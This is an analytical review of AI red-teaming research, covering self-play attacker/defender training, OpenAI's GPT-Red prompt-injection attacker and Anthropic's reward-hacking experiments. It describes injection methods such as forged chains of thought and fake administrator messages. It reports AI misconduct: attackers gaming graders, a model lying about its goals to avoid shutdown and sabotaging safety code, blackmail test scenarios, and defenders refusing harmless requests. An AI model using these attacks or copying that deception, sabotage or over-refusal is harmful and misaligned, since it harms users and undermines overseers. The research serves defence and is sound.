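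This criticism holds for the simplified game but is weaker for the actual training, where half the seeds are harmless and the model loses reward for refusing them. Excessive refusal still occurred when Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model without hidden reasoning. The model answered only 52.8% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 98.4%.

Another design with shared parameters, Safety Self-Play, is more exposed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, have a judge score each answer s from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance, and set the rewards as

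$$r_{\text{attack}} = \frac{s-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{defence}} = \frac{5-s}{4}$$

All the seeds are harmful, so a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum reward. The method's main addition is a store of past failures. Training returns most often to the failures with the lowest rewards and to those it has seldom revisited, and drops each one once the model handles it. This should reduce forgetting, which is one cause of the cycles that self-play can fall into, but a dropped case returns only if the model fails on it again. Training cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' suffix search against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 85.2% to 1.7%. A model that refused everything would also score well on that test, so the result means little without a test on harmless requests.

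La Malfa and colleagues' other objection concerns the shared parameters. They argue that the model drifts towards "self-consistency", in which it writes attacks that it can already handle. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, training reinforces it while removing the weakness that let it through. Because both changes act on the same parameters θ, improving one role may damage the other. For a small training step of size η that improves the defender, they estimate the attacker's expected reward J_A afterwards as

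$$J_A(\theta^{+}) \approx J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J_A,\; \nabla_\theta J_D\rangle$$

where J_D is the defender's expected reward and the angle brackets measure how far the two roles want to move the parameters in the same direction. The formula shows that the roles are linked, but not that the attacker loses skill. In a zero-sum game, a better defender lowers the attacker's expected reward even when the two are separate models, simply because the target is harder. The analysis also leaves out the role instructions, which let one network behave quite differently as attacker and defender. Whether the roles really interfere is therefore a matter for experiment.

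Liu and colleagues had already seen one sign of interference. Late in training, the Llama model refused to write attacks about 25% of the time, as if the defender's caution had carried over to the attacker. The Qwen models refused at most 0.11% of the time. The team attributes Llama's higher rate to its general tendency to refuse too much, and the rate did fall to 7% in the version without refusals.

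La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and trains two small add-ons called LoRA adapters, one to attack and one to defend. The adapters contain between 50 and 250 million parameters, at most 3.3% of the model's size, and updating one doesn't change the other. The method otherwise largely follows Self-RedTeam and uses the same prompts and judge. The last two rows of the table show how many of 100 attacks succeeded against the original Qwen model, as judged by GPT-5.4.

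| Test | Size | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| | 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| | 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 3B | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| | 7B | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| | 14B | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 3B | – | 18% | 35% |
| | 7B | – | 9% | 24% |

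The separate attackers were clearly stronger at both sizes. When the two methods were tested against each other, the separate attackers also succeeded more often, at 17% and 18% against Self-RedTeam's defenders, compared with 6% for Self-RedTeam's attackers against the other method's defenders. But better attackers did not reliably produce better defenders. Separate adapters made defenders much better at 3 billion parameters, made little overall difference at 7 billion, and did worse on most safety tests at 14 billion.

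The attack results fit the self-consistency explanation but don't prove it. Besides sharing parameters between the roles, Self-RedTeam changes the whole model, while the adapters leave the original intact, and that difference alone could explain some of the gap. The smallest Self-RedTeam model often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, compared with 73.8% with adapters. Training a single adapter for both roles would show how much of the gap comes from separating them. Adapters can fail too, and some runs collapsed into nonsense such as long rows of exclamation marks.

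### Separate models and other games

Paulus and colleagues gave the attacker and defender separate parameters and abandoned the zero-sum reward. They also replaced scores with comparisons, so the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Language models tend to do this more reliably than they assign scores. For stability, they generated training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model instead of the newest version.

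Their defender was much safer than Self-RedTeam's, and by removing parts of the method they could see why. These are rates of harmful answers for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| Separate models, judge gives scores, trained with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
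| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full method, attacker learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full method, judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full method, no running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The setup in the third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it uses separate models and a different game. It does better than Self-RedTeam on all three tests, but most of the remaining gain came from the judge's comparisons and the running average. Training the attacker halved harmful answers on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. These results only weakly support the view that sharing parameters is Self-RedTeam's main limitation.

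Using separate models did not remove the trade-off with usefulness either. The Llama defender answered 69.9% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 98.8% before training and 72.8% for Self-RedTeam. The Qwen defender resisted some attacks better than Self-RedTeam, but not all. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak, succeeded 7.2% of the time on the Qwen defender and 37.2% on Self-RedTeam, while gibberish suffixes succeeded 25.3% and 23.4% of the time. Paulus and colleagues had trained the defender only against readable attacks.

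In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) report similar work at Microsoft. They first train an attacker against a frozen model, then update attacker and defender in turn, ten steps at a time. Training the attacker first helps because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Without this step, the defender quickly outperformed the attacker and learned less, and the average rate of harmful answers on HarmBench across three runs rose from 4.9% to 7.1%. A larger attacker also produced a safer defender.

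Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender matched Paulus and colleagues' 4.7% on HarmBench, but the earlier figure comes from a test with a different judge, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Training against a changing defender didn't prevent mode collapse in Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers, which settled on a narrow set of story-like disguises. Two methods for encouraging variety didn't fix this. Hidden reasoning may partly explain why Liu and colleagues got more varied attacks, since self-play without it produced the least varied ones.

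### Does the released model keep the attacking skill?

A developer with two models can release the defender and keep the attacker private, as OpenAI does with its attacker GPT-Red. Self-RedTeam trains one model for both roles, so releasing the defender also releases the attacker. Paulus and colleagues conclude that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. This is too strong if they mean that the model will also give harmful answers to ordinary users, since it may attack only under particular instructions. But writing a working jailbreak on request is itself harmful, and Self-RedTeam rewards the model for doing so whenever it receives the attacker's instructions.

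The instructions seem to make the model act as the attacker. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused only 2 of 4,691 requests to write an attack, and La Malfa and colleagues got working attacks from the finished models by prompting them in the same format. Anyone who downloads such a model can do the same, since Liu and colleagues published the instructions. A user of a hosted chatbot might first have to get past the company's own instructions and filters.

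Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say the attacker role needs extra safeguards. They suggest telling the model to refuse prompts that resemble the attack instructions, running a separate classifier over inputs and outputs, and making people agree to terms before downloading the model. They concede that telling the model to refuse won't stop a determined user. Someone running their own copy can also remove the classifier.

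It is much less clear how much skill the training adds. The closest evidence is the success rates of 18% and 9% that La Malfa and colleagues measured, but they give no figure for the original Qwen models under the same instructions, and those models may do about as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues did test their 14-billion-parameter attacker before training, and in conversations of up to five messages it already beat GPT-4.1 on 60% of HarmBench requests, compared with 91% after training. With only one message, training raised success from 33% to 79.5%. They also found that models with their refusals removed were often poor attackers, so a model that is willing to attack is not necessarily good at it.

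If La Malfa and colleagues are right about self-consistency, the flaw they criticise would reduce the security risk, because a released model would contain only a weak attacker. Their adapters offer a cleaner solution, since deleting the attacker's adapter removes everything the model learned in that role and leaves the defender unchanged.

None of these papers reports the comparison that would settle how much attacking skill a released model keeps. A researcher could ask the original model, a copy trained only to defend, and a copy trained by self-play to write attacks for the same harmful requests, with the same number of attempts against several models that none had trained with. The researcher would record how often each model complies and how often its attacks work, first with the exact training instructions, then with reworded ones, and finally with ordinary requests typed into a finished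 chatbot with its filters on. If the self-play copy did no better than the original in any of these tests, the worry about added skill would largely disappear. If it did better only with the training instructions, the concern would mainly be about models that people can download. If it did better with ordinary requests, any customer could use the added skill. A model that refuses all of these requests could still have the skill, so the researcher should also give each model the same brief training to accept them, and then measure again.

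## GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker trained by large-scale self-play

Unlike Self-RedTeam, GPT-Red is a separate attacker model. OpenAI uses it only internally, to look for prompt injections that work on OpenAI's models, and then trains new models to resist them.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the attacker took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. By comparison, a Self-RedTeam run took a few hours on four processors. GPT-Red started with the parameters of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it could already write code and use tools. The team mixed ordinary tasks into the training to preserve such abilities.

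### What GPT-Red can see and change

In each exercise, GPT-Red controls one thing that an outsider plausibly could, such as the text of a web page, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. It can't edit protected files, such as the one holding the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. Its goal might be to make the defender leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

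GPT-Red's input usually includes the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It can also query the defender a limited number of times. The feedback sometimes includes everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities it assigned to each token. Few outside attackers would get that much feedback.

Most of these exercises started as ordinary tasks that OpenAI used to train its models' abilities. The training system interrupts the task when the agent is about to read outside material and lets GPT-Red edit that material first. OpenAI can therefore turn almost any new agent task into an attack exercise.

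Direct injections use a simpler set-up. The developer gives the defender a rule, such as never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker tries to make the defender break the rule by sending it a message. The developer's rule has priority over the attacker's message, an ordering OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy.

### One round of training

Each round has seven steps:

1. The training system picks an exercise and one defender from a group.
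2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal and some background.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time, and the system discards the practice attempts.
4. Automatic checks, some of them run by language models, test whether the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
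5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The system scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender.

In step 3, GPT-Red revises its draft after seeing how the defender responds, as OpenAI's Atlas attacker did. It can also write a program that tests many variants at once. In one exercise, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Wallace and colleagues found that, for an attacker with no special training, refining an attack over a series of queries succeeded more often than making the same number of separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

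The checks in step 4 are there because an attacker can earn reward by cheating, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. Jailbreak exercises need two more checks. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. The other rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation.

For indirect injections, the attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns one only if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. If the defender resists the attack but fails the task, neither earns a reward. This avoids the gibberish problem that Paulus and colleagues found in zero-sum games.

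### Why one defender was not enough

In early self-play experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same problem at Microsoft, so a defender that keeps learning is evidently not enough to keep the attacks varied.

Training against several defenders helps because it can reward the attacker for probing its target and choosing an attack to suit it. In a made-up example, attack A works 60% of the time on one defender and 5% on another, while attack B does the reverse. Against the first defender alone, the attacker does best by always using A. If it meets both equally often, always using A succeeds only 32.5% of the time, but an attacker that first finds out which defender it is facing can succeed 60% of the time.

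OpenAI's defenders included its earlier models up to GPT-5.5. To see what the attacker had learned, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer well. The team takes this as a sign that the attacks are varied, which is right, but it also means that a stolen list of GPT-Red's attacks would be less useful than GPT-Red itself.

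Smaller experiments support the choice of self-play. The attacker was a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the defender was a small GPT-5 model. The attacker's success rate rose when it discovered a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker beat earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the two sides were not just cycling through the same strategies. Self-play also made defenders more robust than training against a frozen attacker did, and it did so faster. When the team trained only the attacker, the attacker did well against its own target but worse against others. These experiments covered only direct injections, and the team has not published the same comparisons for the full-scale run.

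### Exploiting the grader

An attacker can also earn reward by exploiting the grader (the program or model that decides who won). In one exercise, the developer's rules banned emojis, symbols and pictograms from the defender's output. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese and won because the grading program counted ordinary Chinese writing as a breach of that rule, which a sensible reader wouldn't do.

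Wallace and colleagues call such prompts edge cases and report that their attackers often used them. One attacker came to specialise in them, using odd formatting, several languages or special characters wherever the rules or the grading were ambiguous. This is reward hacking, and like the hiders' escape from the hide-and-seek arena, it is something a better defender can't prevent. Training on such cases can harm the defender, because the grader punishes a reasonable answer.

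Faulty grading also distorts the test results. OpenAI says in a note added on 3 August to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it has improved the grading of its direct-injection tests to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit. The grader therefore probably counted some earlier attacks as successful when the defender hadn't really failed, and success rates from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

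### Fake chains of thought

Early in training, GPT-Red mostly wrote crude commands to ignore all previous instructions. Later it found subtler methods, including one that OpenAI calls the fake chain of thought. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The attack inserts text that the target mistakes for its own reasoning.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-Red altered a search result so that part of it read like the defender's own reasoning about a nonexistent company policy. The fake reasoning ended with a decision to run a command that would leak the user's data. The defender treated the decision as one it had already made and ran the command. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, one of the researchers compared the trick to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it.

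Another team, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), found the same weakness and called their version of the attack CoT Forgery in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, published in March. It was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red made its discovery before the team first described theirs in a blog post, and OpenAI has since updated its own paper to acknowledge the team's work. Outsiders can't easily check who was first, but it matters more for security that three researchers outside OpenAI found the attack without anything like GPT-Red.

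Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, the newest from the original GPT-5 family. For each of 313 harmful requests, a second language model forged reasoning in favour of complying, and each forgery was tried once, without revision. Ordinary jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time. The forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. In another test, an agent was asked to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command alone rarely worked on five of the six models, but with forged reasoning it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on all six.

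Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and these labels are supposed to determine how much authority the text has. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify the source mostly by how the text sounds, which an attacker can imitate. They call this role confusion.

To measure it, they placed identical passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only what the labels did. For each token t with internal activity h, it gives the probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning:

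$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t)$$

In a conversation about gardening, the model's real reasoning scored 85% on average with the correct labels and 83% with no labels. It still scored 85% when the team labelled the whole conversation as the user's.

Two further tests suggest that style causes the failure. When a second model rephrased the forged reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target's usual style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd reasons for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%). Role confusion also seems to explain why ordinary injections work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

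### Attacks in new settings

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and two government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, nearly always, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

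OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in these scenarios, which differed from those in its training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The gap between GPT-Red and human attackers is probably smaller than it looks. Wallace and colleagues describe the human result of 13% as an average success rate, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched it by writing a single attack without any practice. The 13% therefore seems to reflect a typical human attack, whereas GPT-Red could refine its attacks against the defender. Hundreds of people working together might do far better, as they did when Nasr and colleagues offered prizes for breaking published defences.

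GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so comparing the two gives a better measure of what the training added. GPT-5.5 improved a great deal when it too could practise on the defender, so part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from that practice. But GPT-Red still succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office to run a vending machine. Vendy talks to customers on the messaging service Slack, orders stock and sets prices. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. It did this by adding false information that made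 a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

This is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, although the simulation closely matched the real machine. The evidence comes from only one system, and the stakes were low. OpenAI says it reported the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested.

The third test used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker had to get the agent to leak data in ten new scenarios, and could attempt them in any order and apply lessons from one to the next. Over three runs each, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks. GPT-Red's training seems to have mattered most for hard targets, as Chen and colleagues also found with their much smaller attacker.

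Wallace and colleagues state that these results don't mean that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never produces. GPT-Red has had less training in attacks that use images or spread over several messages, and MIT Technology Review reports that it is still weak at both. OpenAI also gives GPT-Red attacks that people have found and asks it for every variation.

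### How much harder GPT-5.6 is to attack

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used its injections to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026. Sol is the largest, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. For part of the testing, the team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held out the stronger half. It also held out some sets of tasks and all of agentic coding.

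OpenAI has published several measures of the result:

| Test | What the figure counts | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Attempts that succeed | – | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Attempts that succeed | – | Under 4% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Attacks resisted | 5.2% (GPT-5.1) | 95.9% |
| Strong attacks and tasks kept out of training | Attacks resisted | – | From just over 50% to 89% |
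| Human attacks saved from the contest | Attacks resisted | – | 100% |
| Known attacks through search and other tools | Attacks resisted | 42.3% (GPT-5.1) | 91.0% |

The figure of under 4% can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's 84% success on GPT-5.1, because it is a success rate per attempt and the 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives 3.8% for what is probably the same test. At that rate, an attacker making 48 independent attempts in each scenario would also succeed in about 84% of scenarios. GPT-5.6 is very likely much harder to attack than GPT-5.1, but these two figures don't show how much harder.

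GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adjust each attack during the test, but it had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed, so it had never learned from its successes and failures against that model. KataGo's improved versions also did well against the attackers they had trained on, but then lost to new ones. A tougher test would be to train a new attacker against a frozen copy of GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans stronger versions of GPT-Red, so it may be able to report the results of such a test.

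The large gain on fake chains of thought could mean that the model recognises where text came from, and so resists any disguise, or that it has memorised what known attacks look like. Ye and colleagues draw this distinction and believe that current defences mostly rely on memorisation. A model that had memorised the pattern could score well on OpenAI's test, because all the attacks came from one attacker that specialised in this method. The model scored lower, between about 50% and 89%, on attacks and tasks kept out of training, which suggests that its resistance only partly generalises. However, OpenAI chose those attacks for their strength, so some of the drop reflects difficulty rather than novelty. Running Ye and colleagues' classifier on GPT-5.6 would help to settle the question, but only OpenAI can do this because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

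Training against injections did little to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had also trained on less. According to the system card, Sol resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. The card also shows that a larger model isn't necessarily safer, since the smaller Terra resisted 94.6% of the known attacks through search and other tools, compared with 91.0% for Sol.

A model can seem safer because it refuses more requests. OpenAI says it checked for this and found normal abilities unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures. Detailed results would be useful because the defenders that Liu, Paulus and their colleagues trained all refused more harmless requests than before.

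### Tests from outside OpenAI

All the figures in the table come from OpenAI's own tests. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6, but it also got those numbers from OpenAI.

Few outside results cover GPT-5.6. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relays a comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If this second-hand report is accurate, GPT-5.6 is weaker on that benchmark than OpenAI's perfect score on the saved contest attacks would suggest.

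*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injections, covers earlier models. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 12.6% on GPT-5.4. OpenAI started training its models on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red with GPT-5.2, according to the GPT-Red paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. This training may have contributed to the drop, but many other things changed between the two models, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano had the lowest attack success rate of the three, at 8.4%.

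*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) repeats OpenAI's own figures for its next generation, 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) found much lower robustness in coding agents that control robot arms. Across five set-ups with GPT-6 Sol and related models, instructions hidden in emails, suppliers' updates and software output succeeded between 82% and 91% of the time. The exact percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the sample may have been tiny. Still, robustness in familiar office tasks may not extend to robots.

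The way a test counts successes can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of model does. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same set of runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when every use of the tool that the attacker wanted counted, but 1.2% when the agent also had to fill in the attacker's details.

Gray Swan's own trained attacker, Shade, could provide a more independent check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used Shade to test a new model, but warns that it was trained against Claude models, so comparisons between different companies' models need care. GPT-Red was trained against OpenAI's models, so it has the opposite bias. A fair comparison would train a new attacker against each company's model, with the same budget for each.

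### A small failure rate, repeated

A failure rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.0005 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The table also shows the result for the 3.8% that The Decoder reports for stronger injections.

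| Independent attempts | At 0.05% per attempt | At 3.8% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |

An attacker who places an injection on a busy web page could reach thousands of agents without further work. OpenAI says its tests on the contest scenarios leave out the safeguards around the model, so real attackers should succeed less often than in these tests.

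Real attempts are rarely independent, because some targets are weaker than others. Suppose 1% of scenarios have a weakness that lets 5% of attempts through, and the other 99% can't be beaten. The average success rate is again 0.05%. An attacker who makes one attempt in each of 1,000 random scenarios still has about a 39% chance of at least one success, but one who makes all 1,000 attempts in a single random scenario has only about a 1% chance, because that scenario is probably one of the safe ones. An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

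The results for Claude Opus 5 show this effect on a small scale. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, so 15 independent attempts should have succeeded about 3% of the time, or at least 2.2% after allowing for rounding, but the Space Lab reports 2.0%. In the public contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. That supports using an average rate for a large crowd attacking many scenarios, but not for one person repeatedly attacking the same target.

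The chance of success can also change as people react to earlier attempts. A company that notices a run of failed attacks can lower it by blocking the account or changing its filters. An attacker can raise it by learning from failures, and can reuse an attack that has worked. In the note of 3 August, OpenAI defines its success rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. If those queries include GPT-Red's early drafts, the average success rate understates how often its finished attacks work.

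## Learned cheating that spread to sabotage in an Anthropic experiment

Some of OpenAI's attackers earned reward by exploiting a faulty grader instead of fooling the defender. If training rewards such tricks often enough, a model might start looking for loopholes in tasks unrelated to attacks. Anthropic ran the best-known test of this idea. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then lied and sabotaged safety research.

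The model in this experiment learned to exploit the programs that graded its work. This was not adversarial training, because the model had no opponent and nobody rewarded it for writing attacks. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether a habit of exploiting can spread, but only indirect evidence about models trained as attackers.

### What the model learned besides cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues first told a model how it could cheat, by training it on documents describing the cheats in one version of the experiment and by putting hints in its prompt in another. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats worked. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that these were real coding environments from Claude's development. A typical cheat is to end the program before any test can run, so that the grader records no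 failures.

The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained or told it to deceive. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that admitting it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers would get it shut down, so it made up a harmless answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, the pursuit of aims that a model's developers don't want.

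*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the version with hints on an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which made cheating the reliable way to pass. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Misalignment was measured as the average of ten scores, eight of which came from conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour. The other two came from office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

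Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. It didn't rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat, so the cheating probably caused it, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The study covers only one model and one environment, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to Claude or to Anthropic's private training methods.

### Why cheating might bring other behaviour with it

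Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. The term comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns what kind of agent it is from what it is rewarded for. Its original training text contains many kinds of characters, and those who cheat often also lie. Training that makes cheating more likely may therefore make the other traits of such characters more likely too.

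A made-up calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model acts as an untrustworthy character U 5% of the time and as a trustworthy character T otherwise. When the rules forbid cheating, U cheats half the time and T only 1% of the time. If the model cheats, the probability that it was acting as U is

$$P(U\mid \text{cheat}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.05}{0.5\times 0.05 + 0.01\times 0.95} \approx 72\%$$

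Rewarding that act would mostly strengthen U, along with U's other habits. If the rules allow cheating and both characters do it half the time, the probability stays at 5%, so the reward favors neither character. Reinforcement learning does not perform this calculation, but it can have a similar effect by strengthening whatever in the model produced the rewarded act.

Jose and Stastny found more direct support for this explanation. They trained the Llama model on about 19,000 invented documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it used that kind of moral reasoning much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect alone. The behaviors that spread along with cheating therefore seem to depend partly on what the model already associates with cheating.

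### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If this explanation is right, permission to cheat should weaken the link between cheating and other bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this with inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but The Decoder reports that its other malicious behaviour fell sharply. Strict warnings against cheating led to the most misalignment, which is consistent with the made-up calculation. Anthropic says it already uses inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop for cheats it fails to detect.

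Jose and Stastny got a similar result. Their inoculated models cheated but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. But they note that an earlier replication by another group found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

The researchers also tried giving the model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses, then ran the same reinforcement learning. After reading the documents, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents or inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A model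 can therefore say that exploiting a system is legitimate and still learn broader misalignment when rewarded for the exploit.

Inoculation can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt telling it to do so. When the same prompt appeared in later tests on unrelated questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned, even though the model had trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. The figure was 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. In a separate experiment on insecure code, even a harmless instruction to be direct and honest brought out misaligned answers.

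One possible reason is that the model learns to misbehave when it sees something resembling the training prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. These experiments trained models on fixed examples instead of using reinforcement learning, so they don't show how common the problem is in models like Claude. Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that nobody understands well why inoculation works, and that its developers recommend it as only one of several defences.

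### What ordinary safety training repaired

Anthropic also tried reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model then behaved well in casual conversation but remained misaligned in programming work. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved.

The range of situations in the safety training seems to matter. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) lists three measures that worked in Anthropic's experiment: varied safety training, inoculation, and preventing the cheating.

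Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar split in models trained on insecure code. They asked each model ordinary questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Training | Model | Plain questions | Questions with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
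| | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
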